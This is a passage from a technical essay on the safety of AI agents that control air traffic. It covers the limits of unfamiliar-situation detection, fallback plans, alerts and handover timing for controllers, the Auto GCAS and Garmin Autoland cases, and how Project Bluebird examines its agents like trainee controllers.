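false rejection rate + miss rate ≥ ∫ min(p(z), q(z)) dz.

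The right-hand side is the overlap between the two distributions. If the overlap is 0.3 and the operator will tolerate false rejections in 1% of familiar situations, the monitor must miss at least 29% of new situations, whatever score it uses.

Neural networks can create such overlaps even when the original inputs are easy to tell apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance between the network's internal values ranked a dog as less familiar than a training category only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal values hardly recorded the difference. Li and colleagues argue that larger networks and groups of networks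 have the same problem, because they too learn only to separate the categories in their training data.

Software may still be able to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in some situations. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that this is impossible under certain conditions, but notes that some of those conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several cases proved unlearnable become learnable under a less demanding definition of learning. Neither result helps with the silent aircraft, because the data contain no difference to learn.

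The most practical response is to use another source of information. A routine radio call would reveal the silent crew at once, which surveillance data never could. The system can also keep comparing its earlier predictions with what the traffic then did. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) applies this idea to road traffic, where predictions can fail badly even when they look plausible and the reported uncertainty does not rise. The method has mathematical guarantees on its detection delay and false alarm rate. But it can detect a problem only after a prediction fails, and the prediction for the silent aircraft fails only when the crew misses an instruction.

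Conservative limits do not depend on detection. Mallard accepts a plan only if the aircraft stay apart in its simulation for 15 minutes without further instructions. The plan is therefore safe for that time even if a crew is not listening, and the agent does not need to recognise the silent aircraft as long as somebody does within the 15 minutes. For traffic control, this seems better than any of the statistical tests, and it is close to the ensured separation that controllers already learn to provide.

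It works because Mallard's designers thought of lost communication. Their simulation also assumes that a silent aircraft keeps to its lane, which would be false if the aircraft turned away from a storm. Wider margins would cover more surprises but leave less room for traffic. The British failure also showed that running two monitors on separate equipment does not guarantee that they are independent. Designers can look for further cases in advance, but they cannot show that they have found them all.

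### What to tell the operator

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a person taking over when a system reaches the limit of its competence and a person detecting an error that the system has not flagged. Taking over is much easier if the system reports which limit it has reached.

NATS's engineers had no such report in August 2023. According to NATS, the software's log recorded a problem and its time but did not identify the flight plan. The engineers restarted the software and then the servers, while the faulty plan stayed in a queue they did not know about. They and the manufacturer took almost four and a half hours to isolate it. Meanwhile, staff entered flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 people. A log entry with the flight's identity and the message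 "exit point comes before entry point" would probably have saved hours.

An agent's message should be equally specific, because each kind of unresolved situation calls for something different from the operator.

| Situation | What the system could report | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| No safe solution exists | "Separation will be lost in 11 seconds whatever either aircraft does" | Stop trying to keep 5 miles and concentrate on preventing a collision |
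| The search found none | "Four separate conflicts, no plan found with three changes, first loss of separation in 9 minutes" | Resolve one conflict by hand, which leaves three for the agent |
| Data too poor | "Level unknown for 40 seconds, last reported as 31,800 feet" | Ask the crew for their level |
| Outside the design assumptions | "Storm across the two western lanes, plans there not valid" | Control that traffic without the agent's plans |

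The message "no solution" alone would be misleading in three of these cases. A controller could give up on four easy conflicts, or search for a clever manoeuvre when one radio call would solve the problem. "Data unreliable" is little better unless the message identifies the unreliable value. A statistical test should likewise report which property was unusual, because an operator can check "image much darker than in training" against the view outside but cannot use a score of 0.004.

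The minimum standard for detect-and-avoid displays, as NASA describes it, already requires displays to change what they show in the first case. While a drone can still keep its distance, the display marks the headings and altitudes to avoid. Once the drone can no longer do so, every heading and altitude would be marked, so the display must also show a manoeuvre that restores the distance.

If the system is confident in a wrong plan, it will not send a message, so the operator can find the error only by checking the plan's assumptions. The display can make this easier by showing the evidence for each assumption and how old it is. For example, it could show next to the silent aircraft that the crew last answered a call 25 minutes ago.

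## What the system should do when it has no solution

When the system can't find a safe plan, it needs a fallback that its designers chose in advance, because telling an operator why there is no safe plan does not keep the aircraft apart. The system can leave the existing clearances in force, order a simple protective manoeuvre, switch to a backup controller or call a person. The best choice depends mainly on how much time is left.

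### Four fallbacks and their dangers

Leaving existing clearances unchanged adds no new errors, and it is safe if they already ensure separation. An aircraft held at 32,000 feet below crossing traffic can stay there while someone finds a solution. But if its crew already had clearance to climb to 35,000 feet, doing nothing would let it climb into the conflict. Vehicles also differ in how long they can wait. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that a vehicle that takes off vertically can come to rest, whereas an aeroplane has to keep flying and can at best circle. A drone can hover until its battery runs low, but hovering over a runway is not safe.

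A simple protective manoeuvre, such as a climb or a change of level, is quick, and engineers can test it thoroughly beforehand. It is dangerous if another aircraft is in the way or if faulty data send the aircraft in the wrong direction. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a fighter's ground-avoidance system that, after a navigation failure, could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. The designers therefore block the manoeuvre when a component it depends on has failed.

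A backup controller is a second program, usually simpler than the main one and easier to verify. A monitor watches the main program and switches to the backup when necessary. It must switch while the backup can still succeed. Let φ(t; x) be the state that the backup would reach after time t if it took over in state x, and let C be the set of states that satisfy the safety rules. The main program may continue from x only if

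φ(t; x) ∈ C for every t ≥ 0.

The drone approaching the runway, for example, needs 56 metres to stop. If it is 60 metres from a line it must not cross, the monitor can still wait a moment. At 50 metres, the drone has not yet broken any rule, but it will cross the line even if the backup takes over at once.

The backup can also be wrong. NATS's two copies of the same flight plan software failed on the same plan within seconds. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a backup for groups of aircraft, based on a collision avoidance system for drones, and warns against trusting it fully. The program therefore simulates the backup's commands until it has a sequence that keeps the aircraft safe permanently. This checks the particular manoeuvre instead of the whole backup, but the simulation can still be wrong if its data is wrong.

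Switching can also be abrupt. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a study of safety controls on an F-16, calls some existing systems disruptive because they take all authority from the pilot and fly a preset manoeuvre. In a busy sector, an abrupt switch could mean new clearances for many aircraft at once over one radio frequency.

A person can use information that the system lacks, but may have too little time or may not have been following the traffic.

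### How Mallard searches and what it does when it fails

Mallard uses two of these fallbacks together. Every few seconds, it simulates the next hour for all aircraft in the sector and those due to enter within 15 minutes. It repeats the simulation with different winds, slower pilots and lost communication. If any aircraft lose separation in a simulation, it works on the earliest conflict first, because resolving that one may remove or change the later ones.

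Mallard then finds the part of each aircraft's plan that causes the conflict and replaces only that part, using its ranked list of manoeuvres. After each change it simulates all the traffic again. A search might go like this:

1. Aircraft A and B will meet head-on at 34,000 feet in 13 minutes. Mallard moves them into opposite lanes.
2. In its new lane, B will now catch up with a slower aircraft, C. Mallard slows B down.
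3. The slower B will now reach a crossing point at the same time as D. Mallard has B descend to 33,000 feet.

If the simulation then shows no conflict, Mallard accepts the plan at once, even though a more efficient one may exist. If a conflict remains, Mallard has reached its limit of three changes, so it undoes the descent and tries a climb. When it has tried every option for the third conflict, it goes back to the second, and eventually to the first, where it would try a descent instead of the change of lanes.

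At step 2, Mallard could not have moved B back towards its old lane. Once it has moved an aircraft to one side, it cannot reverse that change until the conflict has passed. This rule stops the search from alternating between two incompatible solutions, but it can also exclude plans that would have worked.

If every combination fails, Mallard immediately sends both aircraft in the conflict to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller. It no longer tries to save fuel or meet the levels agreed with the next sector. Kent and colleagues count this outcome as a failure in their tests and call it an attempt to approximate a reasonable recovery. They are right to count it as a failure, because otherwise an agent could pass a test by giving up whenever the traffic became difficult.

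When a search fails, the published algorithm uses its fallback regardless of how much time is left before the conflict. Even if the conflict were 50 minutes away, two aircraft would change level immediately, although a controller could have spent half an hour looking for a better solution. The algorithm also returns the fallback without simulating it, although it simulates every other plan first.

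That omission matters because an aircraft may have to pass through occupied levels to reach an empty one. Suppose an aircraft at 34,000 feet has to descend to a free level at 31,000, past traffic at 33,000. From the start of its descent until it reaches 32,000 feet, it is less than 1,000 feet above or below that traffic's level. At 2,000 feet a minute this takes a minute, during which an airliner at 480 knots flies 8 miles.

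Kent and colleagues do not specify what happens if no level is free. How often this would occur depends partly on what "unoccupied" means. If it means that no aircraft in the sector is using the level, the 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet could run out in busy traffic, especially because each climbing aircraft passes through several. A less restrictive definition would count a level as free if the aircraft can reach it and stay there for 15 minutes without coming too close to any other aircraft. Mallard would then find a free level more often, but it would have to simulate each candidate.

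If there is still no free level, the system should look for the manoeuvre that gains the most time. Mallard's search would reject a descent that resolves a conflict 4 minutes away but creates one 12 minutes away, because it is not a complete plan. Such a descent would be well worth having as a fallback, as long as the system tells the controller about the second conflict. The controller can also ask neighbouring sectors to hold back further traffic.

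Ideally, the system would detect the shortage earlier. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability for the requirement that an action now must not remove every safe action later. An agent could check in each cycle that every aircraft still has a level to go to, and treat the loss of the last one as a problem even while its main plan is working. This would reduce the sector's capacity, because some levels would have to stay empty.

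### Why 15 minutes of silence leaves time for a person

Mallard's test for 15 minutes of lost communication also gives a controller time to take over. Suppose the aircraft pass it at 10:00:00, but five seconds later the simulation shows a conflict at the far end of the window, at 10:15:03. If the search for a new plan fails, the aircraft are still safe for almost 15 minutes on their current clearances. A controller could study the traffic for five minutes and still have about ten to act.

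The best fallback in that situation is to call the controller and change nothing. The agent must also hold back clearances it has planned but not sent, because the test covers only clearances the aircraft already have. A climb due at 10:02, for example, might make the conflict happen sooner.

This margin disappears if something happens that the simulation did not include. An aircraft may climb to the wrong level, turn away from a storm or enter the sector unexpectedly, and the resulting conflict can be any number of minutes away. If a conflict first appears 4.4 minutes away, an assumption has probably failed, because Mallard would normally have found it more than ten minutes earlier.

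### A time budget for a conflict 4.4 minutes away

The eastbound and northbound airliners whose paths cross at the same level lose separation after 4.4 minutes. If a controller takes over and has one of them descend 1,000 feet, the descent must be complete before then.

Some of the durations come from studies, and the others are assumptions. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) tested spoken alerts that lasted 4 to 6 seconds when they used full sentences. For the pilot's reply and the start of the manoeuvre, the quick case uses the Kansas City and Swedish averages of 8 and 20.5 seconds.

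| Step | Quick case (seconds) | Slow case (seconds) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system detects the conflict and finds no plan | 10 | 30 | Assumption |
| The alert sounds and the spoken message ends | 6 | 6 | Gundappa and colleagues |
| The controller grasps the picture and decides | 60 | 150 | Assumption |
| The controller calls and the pilot starts to reply | 8 | 25 | Kansas City average, or an assumed second call |
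| The aircraft starts to descend | 21 | 60 | Swedish average, or an assumed slow crew |
| The aircraft descends 1,000 feet | 23 | 30 | Assumed rates of 2,600 and 2,000 feet a minute |
| Total | 128 | 301 | |

The quick case leaves 136 seconds to spare, but in the slow case the descent ends 37 seconds too late. The largest and least certain figure in each column is the time the controller needs to understand the traffic. Gundappa and colleagues allowed 17 seconds for a takeover (10 for the request and 7 for the response), but they chose these figures themselves, and their participants had only one drone to deal with.

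The time budget is more useful if it leaves out the unknown, which is how long the controller needs to understand the conflict and choose a clearance. The other steps take 68 seconds in the quick case and 151 in the slow one, so the controller has between 113 and 196 seconds. That seems feasible for a controller who has been following the traffic, but much less certain for one who has not.

If the alert sounded only two minutes before the loss of separation, the remaining steps would take 118 seconds even in the quick case, leaving only 2 seconds.

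An agent can use the same figures to decide when to stop waiting. In the slow case, calling the pilot, waiting for the response and descending take 115 seconds. The agent could alert the controller at once, leave the clearances as they are, and send its best available manoeuvre only if nobody has acted by 115 seconds before the loss. This would give the controller as much time as is safe, and the agent would still act if the controller was distracted or unwell.

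### Whether the controller is ready to take over

It makes sense to call a controller because Mallard uses only the manoeuvres in its library. A controller can devise others and can ask a crew about its level or intentions.

But having a person to call is not enough. Gaube and colleagues write that a safe transfer of control requires sufficient situation awareness, and that badly designed oversight can make people responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm. A supervisor who gets an alert 30 seconds before a loss of separation is in that position, because even an immediate, correct clearance would take 52 seconds to separate the aircraft in the quick case.

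People also understand less when they only watch. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) describes how someone who monitors a system without controlling it processes information passively. They may still notice individual facts but understand less well how the situation is changing. In air traffic control, a controller who is only monitoring might know that two aircraft are both at 34,000 feet without realising that their paths cross. The driving research is only indirect evidence about controllers, but it draws on older work on automation in general.

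Taking control can reduce awareness further. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes an experiment in which Hainley and colleagues had 13 people fly a simulated lunar lander. As the automation passed more control tasks back to them, their workload rose and they knew less about their situation. Under high workload they lost track of fuel, altitude and terrain.

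The lunar lander result suggests that the agent should hand back as little traffic as possible, although a study of thirteen people in that setting cannot show how much awareness a controller would lose. If the agent cannot resolve one conflict, the controller could take the two aircraft involved while the agent manages the rest and treats the controller's clearances as fixed. Handing over the whole sector would give the controller a dozen more flights that were causing no trouble. A full handover would still be necessary if the agent's data or assumptions had failed for all the traffic.

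Supervisors' skills can also decline gradually. If an agent resolves 999 conflicts in 1,000, its supervisor handles only the one it could not resolve, with little recent practice on the others. Time spent controlling ordinary traffic helps, but it does not give practice in taking over a half-finished plan. Procter and Rouncefield suggest also training controllers in an agent's methods and limits. Simulator sessions could start when an agent fails to find a solution, which would also provide the missing figures for the time budget.

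Procter and Rouncefield also observed that controllers keep track of how busy their colleagues are and can tell when one is free to help. An agent may not detect that its supervisor is on the phone, so it should require an explicit response to its alert and call a second person if none comes within, say, 15 seconds.

The evidence supports calling a person when several minutes remain, but not relying on one in the last minute or two. At that point, the system needs a fallback that works without a reply.

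### What the alert should contain

Gundappa and colleagues show how a request for help can mislead if it doesn't explain the problem. In their example, a drone becomes unstable in strong wind at high altitude while its camera shows a mountain ahead. A person who sees only the camera picture might make the drone climb to avoid the mountain, when it needs to descend out of the wind.

In an online experiment, participants chose the correct response more often when the display highlighted the relevant readings and a voice named them. Shortening the message from a sentence to "Strong wind! High altitude!" cut the speech from 3.2 seconds to 2.1 but did not make participants faster or more accurate. Making each highlight appear as the voice named the reading slowed them down.

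Gundappa and colleagues review driving studies that tested the timing of alerts. In one, drivers braked sooner if they heard a first alert 20 seconds before the request to take over. In another, drivers with 5 seconds to take over reacted faster than those with 7 but drove worse. An explanation given at the same time as the request delayed the response. An agent whose search is going badly could therefore give a warning before it is certain that it will need help.

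For the two crossing airliners, the full alert might contain the following, 10 seconds after the conflict appeared:

| Part of the alert | Example |
|---|---|
| What is unresolved | Eastbound and northbound aircraft at 34,000 feet, passing 4.2 miles apart |
| Time left | 4 minutes 14 seconds until they lose separation |
| What the system tried | All combinations of up to three changes. The best was a descent by the eastbound aircraft to 33,000 feet, which causes another conflict in 12 minutes |
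| What it is doing now | Sending nothing to these two aircraft. It will order the descent in 2 minutes 19 seconds unless the controller takes over |

The system needs to speak only the first two parts, because the controller can read the rest. The third part saves the controller from repeating the search and gives a usable first step to anyone willing to deal with the later conflict.

The last part matters most for preventing a clash between the agent and the controller. Without it, each might wait for the other, or both might send instructions at the same time. One could order the eastbound aircraft down while the other sends the northbound aircraft to the same level. When the controller takes over the two aircraft, the countdown should disappear and the display should confirm that the agent will send them no more instructions.

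### A system that acts and then returns control

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has long used a protective manoeuvre to prevent pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffer, the system flies the manoeuvre. It stops as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground, and notifies the pilot at the start and the end. The pilot can interrupt it at any time.

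In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin, one of the developers, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the system has saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the same count.

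The designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third, because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so, which would leave them with no protection.

To avoid this, the designers needed to know how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers measured the time left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground, and used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time than that left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention is not a nuisance.

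A traffic agent cannot wait nearly as long as a system that avoids the ground. Its instruction to an airliner takes 52 seconds to have its full effect even in the quick case, so it has to act while the prediction is less certain, and more of its interventions will prove unnecessary. It also has no manoeuvre as reliable as pulling up, which works because the ground stays where it is, since a descent away from one aircraft can lead towards another. Auto ACAS, the related system for avoiding other aircraft, has to choose among nine manoeuvres instead of using one.

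Returning control is also harder in traffic than in an F-16, whose pilot can fly on once the aircraft is clear of the ground. After Mallard's fallback, two aircraft are at levels that the next sector does not expect, and the agent has already failed to find a plan for them. The agent should resume control of them only when a complete plan has passed its simulation and the controller has agreed.

### An aircraft that lands itself

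Garmin Autoland is closer to a backup controller. If the pilot appears unable to continue, it takes over the whole flight, selects an airport, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) explains that anyone on board can start it with a button and that it can also start by itself.

Emergency Autoland depends on people to keep traffic out of its way. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it does not avoid other aircraft, follow instructions from air traffic control or check whether a runway is closed. It sends a distress call, pauses for 25 seconds so that controllers can move conflicting traffic, then announces its destination and turns towards it. If it loses its satellite navigation signal, it flies straight on until the signal returns.

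The pause is a good idea, but it is short. If other crews respond as quickly as the Swedish average, a controller would have to send a clearance within the first 4.5 seconds of the pause for their aircraft to begin moving before it ends. The controller also does not know where the aircraft will turn, because the system announces the destination only after the pause. Announcing the destination first would let the controller decide which traffic to move.

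The first reported emergency use of Garmin Autoland was on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver (AIN, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*). AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* and Sweeney and Ali's *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) also report it as the first use. Daleo's *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026) reports that it was still the only recorded emergency use in October 2026, when more than 2,500 aircraft had the system.

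The automatic radio message gave the aircraft's position, the words "pilot incapacitation" and a forecast landing in 19 minutes on runway 30 right. The forecast helped the tower controller, who told other pilots about the expected landing, cleared the King Air to land on any runway and held other traffic.

The stated reason was wrong because both pilots were conscious. The operator's chief executive said they had left the system engaged because of cloud, mountains, ice, the unexplained loss of pressure and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency functions. They were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. Another pilot heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency. The tower controller nevertheless described the King Air as having no radio.

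According to the FAA's overview, after an emergency descent the system checks whether the pilot responds and takes over if there is no input. It therefore detects a lack of input, and "pilot incapacitation" is only one possible explanation. The message "No pilot input after loss of cabin pressure" would have been accurate, and might have prompted the controller to find out whether anyone on board could still talk. The pilots also needed a way to correct the message without switching off the system that was flying the aircraft.

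## Examining a system as a trainee controller

Emergency Autoland relies on controllers to keep other traffic out of its way, but an agent that controls a sector has to keep the traffic apart itself. Its developers therefore need evidence that it is competent before it handles real aircraft. Project Bluebird gives its agents much the same practical examination that NATS gives its trainee controllers.

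### A five-month course, adapted for software

Trainees at NATS start with a course called Area Basic. They study subjects such as aviation law and weather in the classroom and practise on a simulator in which somebody plays the pilots. The exercises take place in Medway, a fictional sector that NATS designed to be challenging. Instructors grade trainees on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. Controlling covers the use of headings, climbs and descents, and coordination covers delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed. Human factors includes a trainee's attitude to training and resilience after mistakes.

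Carvell and colleagues spent a year adapting the course into Machine Basic Training, helped by 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. They began with the 39 training objectives that NATS assesses through practical exercises. They kept most of those on safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and left out those on communication and human factors. Developers can run their agents on about 30 practice exercises without limit, but the examination exercises stay hidden, as they do for trainees.

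In the examination, the agent controls three half-hour runs of simulated traffic while an instructor watches. For each run, the instructor grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and writes a report to justify the grades. "Mostly" allows minor errors, while "partly" means significant errors and cause for concern. A separate assessor then reads all the reports and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, but a small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, while a repeated error may.

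### How Hawk and Falcon choose clearances

Two agents have taken the examination. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from interviews with experts, instructors' comments on its practice runs, and training materials. Its main rules resolve conflicts and keep aircraft safe. Hawk then uses a second set of rules to try to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. For example, when two aircraft need to swap levels, Hawk can turn both so that they are far enough apart sideways to pass through each other's level.

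Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and levels, and improves these plans with an optimisation method called CMA-ES. CMA-ES generates a batch of random variations, scores them for safety and efficiency, and centres the next batch on the best ones. It also learns which changes work well together, such as moving a waypoint and delaying a descent. Falcon treats the agreed exit conditions as a constraint, so it should not miss an agreed exit level to shorten a route.

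### Whether the examiners agree

To check how much grades depended on the instructor, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The mean Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59 and Kendall's W was 0.64.

Spearman's correlation compares the order in which two instructors rank the runs. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, 0.59 means that two instructors would agree on which of two runs was better about 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Kendall's W measures the agreement of the whole group, from 0 to 1. It is not independent support for the first figure, because when m instructors rank the same runs without ties,

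mean Spearman correlation = (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

For seven instructors and a W of 0.64, this gives 0.58.

When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, agreement was much lower, so the instructors were responding to something in the runs. They also judged agents about as consistently as they judged trainees. Still, a single instructor's opinion is only moderately reliable. By a standard formula, the average of three instructors' scores for the same run would have a reliability of about 0.81. The examination relies instead on written reports and the assessor to correct a harsh or lenient grade. Even when instructors agree, they may all have overlooked the same fault.

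### Whether the simulator matches the college's

NATS's specialists designed each exercise around particular conflicts, which could disappear if aircraft climbed or turned differently in Bluebird's simulator. To check for this, the researchers took logs of trainees' examination runs, issued the same clearances in their own simulator and compared the flight paths.

| Examination exercise | Trainee runs | Aircraft within the limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
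|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The limits were 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, and instructors thought errors within them were unlikely to change the conflicts. The average errors were about a tenth of the limits or less, and the researchers checked the aircraft outside the limits by hand. This matters because the limits are wide enough that two aircraft, each displaced 2.5 miles towards the other, would close a gap of 5 miles. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that average errors were also well within the limits in all 31 practice exercises.

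This is good evidence that the simulator reproduces the college's simulator, but real aircraft are less predictable. For real sectors, Bluebird uses a different model, fitted to recorded flights. In a week of traffic, its predictions of how fast Boeing 737-800s would descend were wrong by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for a standard industry model. An error of 566 feet per minute would still put an aircraft more than 1,000 feet from its predicted level after two minutes. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) does not yet claim to have shown that the simulator is accurate enough for its intended uses.

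### The grades

Carvell and colleagues report two rounds. In the table, "pass" means that the assessor rated the competency satisfactory.

| Agent and round | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Revised Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their agreed exit levels. One missed by enough to involve two other sectors, and the assessor noted that Hawk had not made it circle to give it time to descend. The developers then gave exit levels more priority and changed Hawk's rules to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level.

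In CANSO's interview *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS explained one of the January failures. The team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the examination, and as a result it sometimes struggled with long-term planning. Cannon blamed processing power, not the agent's logic. The agent was probably Falcon, whose optimisation needs far more computation than Hawk's rules. Faster code may well solve the problem, but until it does, the failure is a fair result, because an agent controlling real traffic would also have to keep up. Cannon expected to examine the agent again later in 2025, but the published August grades cover only Hawk.

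Pepper and colleagues describe the revised Hawk as close to a passing grade. It failed only one competency, but that competency is the most important.

### Failing on safety without losing separation

Falcon failed on safety although no aircraft lost separation in any of its runs. The assessor also wrote of Hawk that separation "was maintained throughout", but listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk made safe only by adding headings afterwards.

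In the first example of ensured separation, the controller limited a climb to 32,000 feet, below crossing traffic, until a turn made it safe to climb further. An agent could instead clear the aircraft to 35,000 feet and turn it a minute later, at the same moment as the controller did. The two radar recordings could be identical. But if the radio had failed during that minute, the agent's aircraft would have lost separation, so an instructor would mark the agent down even though it turned the aircraft in time.

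A little arithmetic shows why this is fair. Suppose an agent relies on a later instruction six times in the 90 minutes of the examination, and one in 100 of these instructions arrives too late. The chance of finishing without a loss of separation is

0.99⁶ ≈ 94%.

In continuous service, the same agent would lose separation about once every 25 hours. An instructor who grades the agent's technique can find the fault in an afternoon, but 90 minutes is far too short to reveal faults that rarely occur.

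### Expert grades and numerical scores

Software could detect this fault too. After each clearance, it would simulate the traffic with no further instructions and record whether any aircraft lost separation. Bluebird's simulator already includes indicators of this kind, and it also records actual losses of separation, fuel use and the number of clearances issued. It can run a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so ten hours of computing would cover 1,000 half-hour runs, which would take one instructor months to watch.

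Numerical scores are therefore better for faults that somebody has already defined, while instructors can notice others. The assessor could point out that Hawk "did not try circling the aircraft" without needing a score for it, and Hawk's developers learned more from that comment than they would have from a low mark for coordination. Scores are also easy to exploit. An agent trained only to ensure separation could do so by keeping every aircraft low and far apart. Its developers would then have to add a penalty for wasted fuel and decide how much fuel an extra mile of separation is worth, a judgement that instructors make without writing it down.

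Instructors may also favour what they teach. In January, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling, which Carvell and colleagues attribute to the experts who helped to shape Hawk's rules. Falcon tended to look for highly optimised paths instead of orderly, repeatable ones. This preference is partly justified, because a controller who may have to take over must be able to predict what the agent will do. But an unfamiliar solution may still be safe, so it helps that the examination grades controlling and safety separately.

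The two methods work best in sequence. Instructors find a fault, developers turn it into a numerical test and run it on thousands of exercises, and instructors then examine the agent on new exercises. Carvell and colleagues plan to refine numerical measures against expert feedback in roughly this way. But they describe only three examination exercises, so the August round probably reused those from January. If so, the developers had already read comments on how Hawk handled that traffic, and its better grades may overstate how well it would do on new exercises.

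### What the examination leaves out

An agent sends its clearances through a software interface, and the examination does not require it to check a readback. It does not have to negotiate with a neighbouring sector to resolve a conflict. It also does not have to choose which of two urgent calls to make first, because the simulator lets it transmit both at once. Examiners can also switch off the wind in the simulator. An agent that passed would have met the standard in four of a trainee's six competencies, and the missing two include most of what an operator would need from it. Kent and colleagues' list of the examination's competencies replaces controlling with interpretability, which includes standard phraseology, but Carvell and colleagues' detailed list puts phraseology out of scope.

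The simulator already has some of the features a fuller examination would need. Its simulated pilots can respond late or misinterpret a clearance, and a controller can take over individual aircraft while an agent controls the rest. Three further exercises could build on these features.

The first would test acknowledgement. Simulated pilots would respond to 40 clearances, and the examiner would plant six faults: two wrong readbacks, two missing replies, and two correct readbacks after which the aircraft does not move. The supervisor would also give the agent several instructions, one of which could refer to either of two aircraft.

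The traffic determines how quickly a wrong readback must be corrected. Suppose an aircraft at 31,000 feet is cleared to 32,000, below traffic at 33,000, and its crew reads back 33,000. If the crew responds after the Swedish average of 20.5 seconds and climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, the aircraft passes 32,000 feet about 50 seconds after the clearance. If the crew takes another 20.5 seconds to respond to a correction, the correction must be sent within 30 seconds of the clearance. The readback may take up the first 10 seconds, so a limit of 10 seconds after the readback leaves a margin of about 10 seconds.

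The second exercise would test the agent's explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of an imagined trial, points out that a controller can ask a human trainee "why did you do that?" and get an answer in operational language. An examiner could ask an agent the same question about ten of its clearances. To check whether the answers are true, the examiner would remove all the aircraft the agent named as reasons and run the agent again from the same moment. An agent such as Falcon, which searches at random, might change its plan anyway, so the examiner would first repeat the run several times with all the aircraft present.

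Ten controllers would then judge 20 clearances with their explanations, taking up to 30 seconds over each. Five of the clearances would rest on false data, such as a no-fly zone that has expired. Wrong clearances should be far rarer in service, and so harder to catch, so passing this test is only a minimum requirement.

The third exercise would test how a controller takes over from the agent. The controller would supervise the agent for at least 20 minutes. At an unannounced moment, a climbing aircraft would stop reporting its level, 5 minutes before its path comes within 5 miles of another's. If replies and the descent are slow, the controller has to issue a clearance at least 115 seconds before that point. If the agent takes 10 seconds to detect the problem and 6 to announce it, the controller has 169 seconds to understand the traffic, ask the crew for its level and choose a clearance.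 In a second run, the controller would deliberately leave the alert unanswered.

| Exercise | Suggested pass criteria |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The agent corrects both wrong readbacks within 10 seconds, calls again after 15 seconds without a reply, and reports both aircraft that have not moved after 60 seconds. It queries no more than one of the 34 normal exchanges and asks which aircraft the supervisor meant |
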